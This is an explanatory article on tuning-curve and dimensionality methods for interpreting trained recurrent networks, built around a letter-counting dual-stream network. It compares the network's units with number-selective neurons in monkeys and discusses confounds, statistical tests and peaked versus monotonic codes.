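# Tuning curves and dimensionality analysis in trained recurrent networks, and what they show about what a network represents

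## What is a recurrent network, and what can be read from its units?

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that takes in a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Engineers use them for speech and text. Neuroscientists train them on tasks they also give to monkeys and human volunteers, and compare the network's internal activity with brain recordings. The methods for this comparison come mostly from neurophysiology. Researchers present many stimuli, record the activity, work out what each unit or neuron responds to, and estimate how many dimensions the joint activity fills.

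*Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that counts letters in small pictures. The paper reports that the network's internal activity resembles recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of macaque monkeys, a brain region where many neurons respond selectively to the number of items in view. Whether this resemblance shows that the network represents number depends on what the methods measure and on what "represents" means.

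### The update rule

A *unit* is one element of the network, loosely modelled on a neuron, and its *activation* is a single number. Units affect one another through weighted connections. The weights start out random, and training changes them in small steps that reduce a loss, which is a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. For the simplest recurrent design, which Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, lay out for readers from biology, the update rule is

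$$h_t = f(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the *hidden state* at time step $t$, a list with one activation for each unit in the recurrent layer, and $x_t$ is the input at that step. The matrices $W_h$ and $W_x$ hold the connection weights from the old state and from the new input, $b$ holds a constant offset for each unit, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. Another set of weights turns the state into an output. All these weights stay the same from step to step, so a network that runs for twelve steps is equivalent to a feedforward network of twelve identical layers with a new input at each. The training algorithm can therefore work back through the steps from the error at the end to find how much each weight contributed to it.

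A single unit can count items if both of its weights are 1, its offset is 0, and $f$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The input is 1 whenever a new item appears and 0 otherwise, so for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 the unit's state is 1, 1, 2, 3. In a trained layer of a thousand units, the count may appear in one unit's activation or only in a combination of hundreds of them, and inspecting the layer's million weights seldom shows which.

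A time step is a position in the sequence and has no fixed duration. In the counting network, one step is one glimpse of the picture. Stimuli that an animal receives seconds apart can enter the network on consecutive steps. To match neurons more closely, many modellers use a continuous-time version of the rule, in which activations move toward their new values at a set rate.

### From a table of activations to tuning curves and geometry

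To record from a network, a program runs it on a set of stimuli and saves every activation. This produces a table in which each row is one stimulus at one time step and each column is one unit. Thompson and colleagues recorded 1,024 units over 12 time steps for 5,000 images, which makes 60,000 rows and about 61 million numbers. Anyone can download the recordings through a link in the Summerfield Lab's code repository, *Zero-shot visual numerical reasoning with dual-stream glimpsing recurrent neural networks*.

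Every later analysis starts from this table. Take one column, sort its entries by the number of items in the picture (the *numerosity*), and average within each number. For unit $i$ and number $n$ this gives

$$\bar r_i(n) = \frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{s \in S_n} r_i(s)$$

where $S_n$ is the set of rows whose picture holds $n$ items and $r_i(s)$ is the unit's activation in row $s$. Plotted against $n$, these means form the unit's *tuning curve*.

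The 1,024 activations in a row are the coordinates of one point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the point moves as the stimulus changes. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, call the set of distances between these points, one for every pair of stimuli, the representational geometry. They show that a population's tuning curves determine its geometry, but that many different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry. In this small invented example, units A and B belong to one network, units C and D belong to another, and the entries are mean responses.

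| Number of items | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The first network has one unit with a peak at 2, unit B, and the second has none. The distances between points are the same in both networks because the second pair of columns is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. The point for 2 lies 1.41 from each of the points for 1 and 3, and those two lie 2 apart. A researcher would therefore find a difference between the networks by counting units with a peak at 2, but not by measuring distances. A linear decoder, which predicts the number from a weighted sum of activations, does equally well on both.

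Tuning curves are older than dimensionality analysis. Hubel and Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and found that the firing of many of them depended on the position and orientation of an edge. Plotted against orientation, the response formed a bell-shaped curve around a preferred orientation. Once researchers could record or image many neurons together, they also began to study what a simple decoder could read out of the population and the geometry of its responses. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, treat this as an approach to both biological and artificial networks. Yang and Wang say more generally that most methods for investigating neural circuits apply directly to artificial networks. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes work in which Andrade-Ortega and colleagues recorded a neural population during a task of detecting touches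 and sounds, trained recurrent networks on the same task, and found similar low-dimensional trajectories in both.

Kriegeskorte and Wei warn that a tuning curve describes a response, and that anyone who takes it for a mechanism will tend to overlook influences other than the stimulus. In a recurrent network, the update rule includes such influences, because it makes the activation at step $t$ depend on the state at step $t-1$ and hence on everything that came before. Averaging over rows removes that dependence.

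### Three meanings of "represents number"

A claim that a unit or a layer represents number can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest meaning of "represents" is *covariation*, in which the activity differs, on average or in its distribution, between one number and another. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of the concept across four disciplines, places a meaning of this kind at the bottom of its scale. Under that meaning, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour, so heart rate represents excitement. A tuning curve that is reliably not flat establishes covariation.

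*Decodability* is a stronger claim than covariation. To test it, a researcher fits a decoder to the activity on some trials and checks whether it recovers the number on others. If a unit's activity covaries with number but is the same for 2 and 4, no decoder can tell 2 from 4 using that unit alone. Adding a second unit with a different tuning curve may make it possible to tell them apart. How well number can be decoded also depends on the decoder, which the researcher supplies and which may not resemble anything in the network.

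The strongest of the three is *use*, meaning that the network's later stages turn this activity into its answer, so changing the activity changes the answer predictably. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) argues that successful decoding from a brain region shows that information is present there, while calling it a representation also implies that other regions read it out, with effects on behaviour. The ideal test is to control the activity experimentally.

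Information can be decodable from a network's units even when it has little effect on the network's output. Yang and Wang describe an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried a strong signal about the irrelevant feature even though it hardly influenced the choice. A recurrent network trained on the same task reproduced this pattern, and its dynamics showed how. Both signals entered the network, where a decoder would have found them, but only the relevant one accumulated over time.

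Testing for use also requires choosing what to intervene on. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and examined two that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They tried to impair each task while sparing the other by setting part of the hidden activity to zero at every time step. When $f$ was tanh, silencing the units most specialised for each task gave a separation score of 0.00. Silencing *subspaces*, sets of directions in the activation space that may combine many units, raised the score to 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles to one another and to 0.47 without that restriction. When $f$ was softplus, silencing units gave 0.59. A test on single units can therefore miss a division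 of labour that exists at the level of the population, and whether it does can depend on something as minor as the choice of activation function.

Nobody has settled which of these meanings the word "representation" should have. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026), by a group of philosophers and neuroscientists, discusses the question at length. To judge the counting network, we only need to distinguish covariation, decodability and use.

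### A network that counts letters

In Thompson and colleagues' task, a network reports how many letters, from 1 to 5, a small greyscale picture contains. The letters sit on an invisible six-by-six grid, and all the letters to be counted in one picture are the same, so counting distinct shapes does not help. Training used 100,000 pictures with the letters B, C, D and E at three average brightness levels (*luminances*). The hardest test used F, G, H and J at three other luminances. Thompson and colleagues call success on such pictures, without further training, zero-shot counting. A second version of the task includes up to two distracters, always the letter A, which the network must not count.

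The network receives each picture as twelve glimpses, because human viewers made about twelve eye movements in three seconds. A fixed random procedure picks the glimpse positions near the letters and covers every letter at least once. Each glimpse supplies its content and its position as separate inputs. The content is a version of the picture that magnifies the area around the fixation point and compresses the rest, and the position is a pair of coordinates. This separation roughly copies the primate visual system's division into a ventral stream for what an object is and a dorsal stream for where it is.

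Two layers of 512 units encode content and position, and a joint layer of 1,024 units merges them and feeds the recurrent layer. The layer sizes listed in Thompson and colleagues' preprint match the update rule. Each recurrent step takes in 2,048 numbers, 1,024 from the new input and 1,024 from the old state, and produces 1,024. The function $f$ leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1, so an activation can be negative, unlike a neuron's firing rate.

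The recurrent layer feeds a *map layer* of 36 units, one for each cell of the grid, and a linear readout with five outputs computes the answer from that layer. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for a wrong number and one for a wrong map of where the letters are. The second loss pushes the recurrent layer to carry the letters' locations. Since the number equals the count of marked cells in a correct map, some of the recurrent layer's sensitivity to number could be a by-product of carrying those locations.

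The network needs both inputs because each is ambiguous alone. Three glimpses of identical letters could show three letters, or two letters with a return to the first. Two nearby positions could belong to one letter or to two neighbours. Thompson, Sheahan and Summerfield (2023), in *Learning to count visual objects by combining “what” and “where”*, had shown the second ambiguity with a smaller network that took six glimpses. They wrote a rule-based counter that used the contents of the glimpses only when it could not solve a picture from their positions. A network given only positions reached 100% accuracy only on the pictures that the counter could solve without the contents.

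The table gives the accuracy of the 2024 network and its variants on unfamiliar letters and luminances together, averaged over 20 training runs. Guessing would score 20%.

| Network | Letters only | With distracters |
|---|---|---|
| Full dual-stream network | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Without position input | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| Without content input | 80.4% | 42.1% |
| Positions shuffled against contents | 79.4% | 87.6% |
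| Without the map loss | 85.3% | 93.9% |
| Convolutional network | 63.0% | 25.5% |
| Convolutional network with map loss | 90.7% | 33.6% |

The baseline is a convolutional network, a standard image classifier that receives the whole picture at once. It scores 99.9% on familiar letters and luminances, compared with 99.0% for the dual-stream network, so it learned the task, and the 34-point gap on new pictures is a failure to generalise. Recurrence alone does not close this gap, since a recurrent network that received the whole picture twelve times reached only 42.9%.

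The headline figures make the two streams' contribution to the advantage look clearer than it is. With letters only, adding the map loss raises the convolutional network's accuracy from 63.0% to 90.7%, which closes most of the gap with the full model. With distracters, the map loss hardly helps the convolutional network, but the comparison is uneven. The dual-stream network used for that task includes a convolutional module that the researchers had pretrained to tell targets from distracters on all the letters and luminances, including those in the test. Without this pretraining, the dual-stream network's accuracy fell to 42.9%. The letters-only version has no such module, and the test letters are new to it.

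For the input removals, Thompson and colleagues left out the input during training as well as at test, so each row describes a different network that had to learn without it. The result shows that position information helps a network learn to count in this way. It does not show which recurrent units, or which directions in their joint activity, the full network relies on.

For the inside of the network they turned to the recurrent layer of the letters-only version, which they equate with the posterior parietal cortex. They recorded it on the pictures with unfamiliar letters and luminances and looked for four signatures known from brain recordings. All four are summaries of the activation table, taken without altering any activity, so they bear on covariation and decodability and leave use open. The researchers report finding each of them:

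- More units have their largest mean response at the smallest or the largest number tested than at the numbers in between.
- The responses of individual units ramp up or down over successive glimpses, much as the firing of some parietal neurons ramps up while a monkey judges a number.
- The averaged tuning curves are roughly bell-shaped and broaden as number grows, and a Gaussian fits them better on a logarithmic number scale, where equal ratios are equally far apart, than on a linear one.
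- The population activity has few dimensions, and a plot of the mean responses to the five numbers shows them in order along a curved "number line".

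## How is a unit's tuning curve measured across different kinds of stimulus?

The 5,000 test pictures that Thompson and colleagues used for their recordings, all with unfamiliar letters and luminances, included 1,000 for each number from 1 to 5. The researchers reduced the recordings to averaged tuning curves in four steps:

1. For each unit, they averaged the activation over the 1,000 pictures of each number, separately at each glimpse. This gives 60 means per unit.
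2. They averaged over the twelve glimpses, which leaves five means per unit.
3. They took the number with the largest of these five means as the unit's *preferred number*.
4. They put all units with the same preferred number into one group and averaged their curves.

If $\bar r_i(n,g)$ is the mean activation of unit $i$ for number $n$ at glimpse $g$, the steps are

$$\bar r_i(n)=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{g=1}^{12}\bar r_i(n,g),\qquad p_i=\arg\max_n \bar r_i(n),\qquad T_k(n)=\frac{1}{|U_k|}\sum_{i\in U_k}\bar r_i(n)$$

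Here $p_i$ is the unit's preferred number, $U_k$ is the set of units that prefer $k$, and $T_k$ is that group's curve. The Gaussian fits use the five group curves, which have five points each, so 25 numbers summarize about 61 million.

In this invented example, the first three rows show how three units might look after step 2, and the last row shows the result of step 4 for the units that prefer 3.

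| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Preferred number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Unit Q | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Unit R | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Average of P and Q | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3 |

The group's average curve lies between the curves of its two units and matches neither. Unit P falls to a fifth of its peak on both sides, while unit Q never loses more than a quarter of its peak. Q also has more influence on the height of the average curve because its activations are larger. For recordings from monkeys in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026) rescaled each neuron's curve to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, which keeps the most active neurons from dominating. With this rescaling, the average of P and Q would be 0, 0.58, 1, 0.60 and 0.33.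 Thompson and colleagues don't describe rescaling their curves this way.

They also don't describe a test that a unit must pass to join a group. Unit R joins the group for 5, although its response might keep rising at 6. A unit whose five means differ only by chance also joins a group, because one of those means is still the largest.

### What an average over twelve glimpses hides

In a picture of five letters, the network needs at least five glimpses to look at each letter in turn. The first four glimpses, a third of those in the average, therefore come before it has looked directly at every letter it has to count.

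As the units ramp up or down over the glimpses, their tuning curves change too, and generally become steeper and sharper toward the end. Units P and R from the table could have arrived at their averages like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P, glimpses 1–6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Unit P, glimpses 7–12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Unit R, glimpses 1–6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
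| Unit R, glimpses 7–12 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Unit P peaks at 2 in the first half and at 4 in the second, but the procedure assigns it a preferred number of 3, where it doesn't peak in either half. Unit R carries no information about number in the first half. Its activity then rises steadily for large numbers and falls steadily for small ones, so averaging makes its tuning curve half as steep as it is at the end.

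Averaging can also stretch a curve to one side. For example, a hypothetical unit might have an activation of 1 whenever the network has looked at exactly two different letters so far, and 0 otherwise. We assume for simplicity that each glimpse lands on a random letter. In a picture of two letters, the unit switches on at the third glimpse on average and stays on, so it is active for about 10 of the 12 glimpses. In a picture of five letters, the running count also passes through 2 and stays there for 1.7 glimpses on average. The unit's average responses to the numbers 1 to 5 are about 0, 0.83, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.14. Its tuning curve therefore has a long tail toward larger numbers, even though the unit is active only when the running count is exactly 2.

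A logarithmic number scale makes this kind of tail look more symmetric, so averaging over glimpses could be part of why a Gaussian fits better on that scale. It is unknown whether the trained network contains such units, but this would be easy to check. The network has looked at every letter by the twelfth glimpse, so a curve measured at that glimpse alone would lack the tail.

### Features that change along with number

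If a unit's response changes with number, the response may actually depend on another property that changes with number, and the counting network's pictures have several such properties.

*Area and contrast.* Every letter is 5 pixels tall and 4 wide, so the boxes around the letters cover 20 pixels (1% of the picture) when there is one letter and 100 (5%) when there are five. The number of pixels that differ from the background and the total length of edges also grow with the number of letters. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, a brain-imaging study of eleven people, suggests that bees, zebrafish and newborn chicks may use this kind of information to do tasks that seem to need a sense of number, relying only on visual responses to orientation and to the fineness of a pattern.

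Letters spread across more of the six-by-six grid when there are more of them. The leftmost and rightmost are on average 2 columns apart with two letters and about 4 columns apart with five.

Every picture gets twelve glimpses, so only the gaze positions carry information about the number of letters. The positions cluster around a single point when there is one letter and form up to five clusters when there are five, which is why the variant without content input could still count the letters in most pictures correctly. A unit that tracked how widely the glimpses scatter would have a tuning curve that rises smoothly with the number of letters.

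Varying the letters and luminances rules out only some alternative explanations for a unit's tuning to number. The same four letters appear at every number, so a difference between the mean responses to 2 and to 4 cannot come from the shape of a particular letter. Overall brightness is also an unlikely explanation. Letters can be lighter or darker than their background, so adding them brightens some pictures and darkens others. But area, edge length, spread and gaze grow with number whatever the letter and luminance, so they could still explain the difference.

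Averaging over letters also doesn't show whether a unit responds to all of them alike. A unit that responded to the number of Fs and ignored G, H and J would have an averaged curve of the same shape as a unit that responded equally to all four letters, but a quarter as steep. Separate curves for each letter would reveal the difference. The network is highly accurate on unfamiliar letters, so its answer generalises, but the tuning of individual units may not.

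Thompson and colleagues argue that signals about eye movements are part of how primates understand a scene, so in their view a unit driven by gaze positions could belong to the counting mechanism. But gaze would be a confound for the claim that the unit responds to the number of objects regardless of how the eyes move.

Two other parts of the same study could help separate these features. To compare the network with human volunteers, the researchers trained a version on a mixture of normal trials and trials in which every glimpse fell on the centre of the picture. Recording the same units on both kinds of trial would show whether their tuning persists without eye movements. The version with distracters would help separate number from area. Its pictures contain one to five target letters and zero to two distracters, in every combination, which lowers the correlation between the number to be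 counted and the total number of letters from 1 to 0.87. The researchers recorded tuning curves only in the letters-only version, where this correlation is 1.

### Control sets and what they leave uncontrolled

The standard remedy is to measure the same unit on several sets of pictures, each of which holds a different feature constant. No single set is enough, because holding one feature constant forces another to change. For circles, this follows from the formulas for area and circumference. The table shows what happens to each feature when the number of circles goes from 1 to 4.

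| Held constant | Radius of each circle | Total area | Total circumference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each circle | unchanged | 4 times | 4 times |
| Total area | half | unchanged | 2 times |
| Total circumference | a quarter | a quarter | unchanged |

*Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adds a set with constant circumference to the sets with constant item size and constant area. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) starts with images of one to nine items in which total area or total circumference is constant. It then makes the comparisons harder by letting the shapes, and later the total areas, differ between the two images in a pair.

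An unintended cue can make a control set easier than the original. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that answer questions about images. In the baseline images, every item had the same size, as in the counting network's pictures. Holding total area constant instead raised accuracy from 20% to 32% for the three weakest models and from 78% to 79% for the other four, probably because each item now shrank as number grew, so a model could infer the number from the size of a single item. Holding the perimeter of the group constant made no significant difference.

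Researchers use several stimulus sets because the unwanted cues change differently with number in each set. A unit that tracks total area will respond more to larger numbers when item size is constant, equally to all numbers when total area is constant, and less to larger numbers when total circumference is constant. If a unit's tuning curve has the same shape in all three sets, total area cannot explain it.

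### The two-way analysis of variance

Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, applied this remedy to the units of a network trained to recognise objects. They showed it 600 images with zero to four dots, divided into three sets. In the standard set, all dots had the same radius. One control set kept total area, dot density and average luminosity constant. The other used random shapes and, where possible, arranged them so that their outline formed a triangle. For every unit they then ran a two-way analysis of variance, a statistical test that splits a unit's responses into parts:

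$$r_{nsj}=\mu+\alpha_n+\beta_s+\gamma_{ns}+\varepsilon_{nsj}$$

The response to image $j$ with number $n$ in set $s$ is the sum of an overall mean $\mu$, an effect of number $\alpha_n$, an effect of set $\beta_s$, an *interaction* $\gamma_{ns}$ and noise $\varepsilon_{nsj}$. The interaction is how the effect of number differs between sets. For each term, the test divides the variation the term explains by the variation among images of the same number and set. The p-value is the probability of a ratio at least this large if the true effect were zero.

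Nasr and Nieder classified a unit as number-selective if number had a significant effect on its response at p < 0.01 and neither the stimulus set nor the interaction between number and set did. Neurophysiologists use the same rule for neurons.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit S, constant item size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unit S, constant total area | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unit T, constant item size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
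| Unit T, constant total area | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unit S responds to number and unit T to total area. T also shows a main effect of number, because its mean response over the two sets rises from 2 at one item to 4 at five items. It shows no main effect of set, because its mean is 3 in both, so only the interaction between number and set distinguishes it from S.

A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that a unit is invariant, meaning that it has the same curve in every set, because the interaction may be too small to detect with the available images. For unit T, the effect of number and the interaction account for equal amounts of variation, so they are equally likely to be significant. If the noise is such that each is significant half the time, about a quarter of units like T will have a significant effect of number and a non-significant interaction. The rule will keep these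 units as number-selective, although they respond only to area.

The strict threshold of p < 0.01 protects against false effects of number, but it makes it easier for a unit to pass the two tests where the desired result is no effect. Using more images makes it harder for a unit like T to pass, but it also makes trivial differences between sets significant. The share of units that pass therefore depends on how many images the researcher used, as Zhang and Wu (2020) demonstrated in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. A researcher can better show invariance by estimating how much the curves differ between sets, with a confidence interval, and checking that even the largest difference in that interval is small compared with the effect of number. Plotting a separate curve for each set, as Nasr and Nieder do for their example units, at least lets readers judge the difference by eye.

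Even a perfect test covers only the features that vary in the stimulus sets. None of these sets would provide information about gaze, which does not exist in a network that receives the whole image at once.

The rule also discards units that might matter, because it keeps only those with a pure effect of number. According to Pohl and colleagues, evidence on the parietal cortex is mixed. Some experiments found responses to number that did not depend on low-level visual features, or on whether the items were seen or heard. In another, activity in overlapping parietal areas depended on both the value and the physical size of numerals. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a population of neurons with mixed responses could reconcile these findings, if later stages can extract number from it regardless of size.

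### One curve for dots and numerals

A more demanding approach is to present number in two formats that look almost nothing alike. In *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, Diester and Nieder (2007) spent months teaching two monkeys to associate the numerals 1 to 4 with the corresponding numbers of dots. *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity* describes a similar design in which crows saw numerals or dots indicating a number from 1 to 5 and had to perform that many actions.

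Seidler and colleagues used the five-number design with two rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw either one to five dots or a numeral for half a second, waited one second, and then released a handle that many times. It then looked at a confirmation symbol to signal that it had finished. Each format had a standard and a control version, which made 20 conditions in total. The dots either varied in size and position or had matched total area and density, and the numerals appeared in one of two fonts. During the task, the researchers recorded 247 neurons in the ventral intraparietal area, a part of the posterior parietal cortex.

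They ran a two-way analysis of variance, with number and format as factors, in 200-millisecond windows that advanced in 20-millisecond steps, rather than averaging over the whole trial. A neuron counted as number-selective if it showed an effect of number, but no effect of format and no interaction between the two, in at least 11 successive windows. The table gives the share of neurons with each effect while the monkey viewed the stimulus and while it waited to respond.

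| Effect | Stimulus on screen | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9.7% | 34.8% |
| Format | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Interaction | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Number only | 8.5% | 34.4% |

The main result is that 34.4% of the neurons (85) were tuned during the planning period, after the stimulus had gone, to the number of hand movements the monkey was about to make. The 8.5% figure is more relevant for comparison with a network that takes a picture as input and outputs the number of letters in it.

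Seidler and colleagues left the standard and control versions out of the analysis of variance because these differ in incompatible ways for dots and numerals, so they did not test each neuron for an effect of dot area. Comparing the two formats makup for much of this omission. A neuron that tracked area would have different curves for dots and numerals, because a numeral 5 does not cover five times the area of a numeral 1.

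The test for such a difference is not very sensitive, though. Neurons fired about 15 spikes per second for their preferred number, or three in a 200-millisecond window, and with so few spikes the test could easily miss a moderate effect of format. Decoding gives better evidence, because decoding across formats can succeed only if they share a code. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the whole population's activity during planning in one format and tested it on the other, with chance accuracy at 20%.

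| | Tested on dots | Tested on numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on dots | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Trained on numerals | 58.2% | 69.4% |

The classifier did almost equally well on dot trials whether it had been trained on dots or numerals. On numeral trials, it scored nine points lower when trained on dots than when trained on numerals, perhaps because dots produce noisier responses or because part of the activity is specific to numerals. Either way, most of what the classifier used was common to both formats.

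The neurons became selective at different moments and for different lengths of time, which a single average over time would have hidden. A classifier trained on activity from the stimulus period reached 47% accuracy on new trials from that period but only 32% on the planning period, where anything above 26% was significant. The code for number therefore changed only partly between the two periods. The counting network could be tested in the same way, by training a decoder at one glimpse and testing it at another.

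Other variables can still change with number when two formats are used. One monkey was correct on 97% of trials with either format when the number was 1, but on 45% of numeral trials and 42% of dot trials when it was 5. Monkeys received fluid only for correct responses, so the chance of a reward fell as number rose in both formats. A neuron that fired most for 1 could have been responding to an expected reward, although a peak at 3 is harder to explain that way.

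For further evidence, the researchers looked at 17 neurons on trials where the monkey wrongly made the neuron's preferred number of movements. When the correct number was one lower, the neurons fired more than when the monkey correctly made that lower number (102% against 70% of their usual peak). When the correct number was one higher, the difference was smaller and not significant. The activity thus seems to follow what the monkey is about to do more closely than what it saw. It could still reflect expected reward, since a monkey that mistakes two dots for three may also expect the reward that usually goes with three.

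The counting network has never learned numerals, so the closest equivalent would be to record its units on pictures in which the letters shrink as their number grows. However, the network might be unable to count letters in such unfamiliar pictures. When Zhang and Wu trained a convolutional network to count and then made item sizes vary 50% more than in training, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%. If the counting network also failed, a changed tuning curve could mean either that the unit had been responding to area all along or that the network could no longer count. Training the network on letters of many sizes before recording would avoid that ambiguity.

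## Does a peak at one number mean that a unit is tuned to that number?

A unit may have a preferred number of 3 because it detects threes, or because its response rises with number and its largest mean falls at 3 by chance. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to look at the shape of the whole curve and check that it doesn't come from the way they sorted the units.

### Peaked and monotonic codes

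Neurophysiologists distinguish two ways a population of units could encode number. In a *labelled-line code*, each unit's response peaks at the number it stands for, so the number can be read from which units are most active. In a *summation code*, the units are monotonic, with some responding more as the number grows and others less, so the number can be read from how active they are.

Recordings from monkeys show both monotonic and peaked neurons. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found parietal neurons whose activity changed steadily as the number of items in the part of the visual field each neuron responds to went from 2 to 32. The effect appeared within 100 milliseconds and did not depend on the size, density or colour of the items. Nieder and his colleagues have mostly found peaked neurons, in the prefrontal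 cortex and in a neighbouring parietal area. The difference may be due to the task. Verguts has proposed, from simulations, that judging which of two quantities is larger favours monotonic units, while judging whether they are the same favours peaked ones.

The evidence in people is indirect. *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* reports that after volunteers adapted to displays of 50 dots, they generally underestimated smaller numbers and overestimated larger ones. Peaked channels explain this if adaptation weakens the channels that peak near 50, because the remaining activity then shifts away from 50 on both sides. Two opposed monotonic channels would shift all the estimates in the same direction. The adapted channels seem to be very wide, though, since adapting to 50 dots affected estimates for displays of 10 to 250 dots.

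A network can also contain both kinds of unit, because monotonic units can combine to produce a peaked one. In this invented example, a third unit sums a rising unit and a falling unit, each with a weight of 1, and adds an offset of −1, which acts as a threshold.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

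The third unit peaks at 3 because each of its inputs levels off. If both inputs were straight lines, their sum would be another straight line, and no threshold could turn it into a peak. Peaks at other numbers require inputs that level off at other points. Several computational models of number work roughly like this, and Roitman and colleagues suggest that the monotonic neurons they found may provide input to the peaked neurons found in other studies.

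A network that names the number does not need peaked units at all. Suppose a single monotonic unit has the activation $x=n$, and the network's answer is whichever of five outputs is largest. Let output $k$ be

$$s_k = kx-\tfrac{1}{2}k^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-k)^2$$

The first form shows that each output is a straight line in $x$, which a linear readout can compute. The second shows that the largest output is the one whose $k$ is closest to $x$. For $x=3$, the five outputs are 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 and 2.5, so the answer is 3. The counting network could use the same method, with $x$ as the number of marked cells in its map layer. Its high accuracy is therefore no reason to expect peaked units in the recurrent layer.

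### Why preferences collect at 1 and 5

A unit whose response only rises with number has its largest mean response at the highest number tested, and one whose response only falls has it at the lowest. If every unit in a layer were monotonic and there were no noise, every preferred number would be 1 or 5. Thompson and colleagues present the excess of preferences at the two ends as a property their network shares with the parietal cortex. That may well be true, but monotonic coding would also produce this excess in both monkeys and networks.

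One of the monkey studies they cite for this excess is Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*. The two monkeys had learned to match the colour of dots but had never had to judge their number. About 10% of the neurons in each of two areas (24 parietal and 28 prefrontal) still responded selectively to number. The most common preferred number by far was 1, and 5 was also common. Viswanathan and Nieder think that most of the neurons that peaked at 5 prefer numbers larger than the experiment included. The response of a neuron that prefers 8 rises all the way from 1 to 5, so within this range it looks monotonic.

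Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, tested whether monotonic neurons alone could produce these results. They simulated 50 rising and 50 falling neurons for each area, with the responses

$$f_+(n)=9.01\log n+40.20+\varepsilon,\qquad f_-(n)=-5.34\log n+54.6+\varepsilon$$

The constants came from curves that other researchers had fitted to Roitman and colleagues' recordings. The noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of 2 for the prefrontal cortex and 4 for the parietal area. Chen and Verguts then sorted and averaged the simulated neurons as Viswanathan and Nieder had done with the real ones.

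The averaged curves were peaked, although no simulated neuron had a peaked curve. Most neurons preferred 1 or 5, but noise shifted some preferences to the numbers in between, especially in the parietal simulation. In that simulation, more neurons preferred 4 than 3, and more preferred 3 than 2, as in the monkeys. Because the responses are logarithmic, a rising neuron's responses to 4 and 5 differ by about half as much as a falling neuron's responses to 1 and 2, so noise more easily shifts the preferences of rising neurons, usually to 4.

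Viswanathan and Nieder had argued for real peaks partly because activity kept falling between one and two steps from the preferred number, even among neurons that preferred 2, 3 or 4. The simulated curves also stayed peaked without the neurons that preferred 1 or 5, so this argument does not rule out noisy monotonic neurons. However, the simulation does not explain why the monkeys' neurons preferred 1 far more often than 5, since equal numbers of rising and falling neurons should make the two preferences about equally common. A larger share of falling neurons would explain the difference, but that requires another assumption.

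### Testing numbers up to 30

Testing a wider range of numbers distinguishes the explanations for a preference at 5. A monotonic unit's preferred number moves up to the new maximum, whereas a peaked unit's response rises and then falls within the range.

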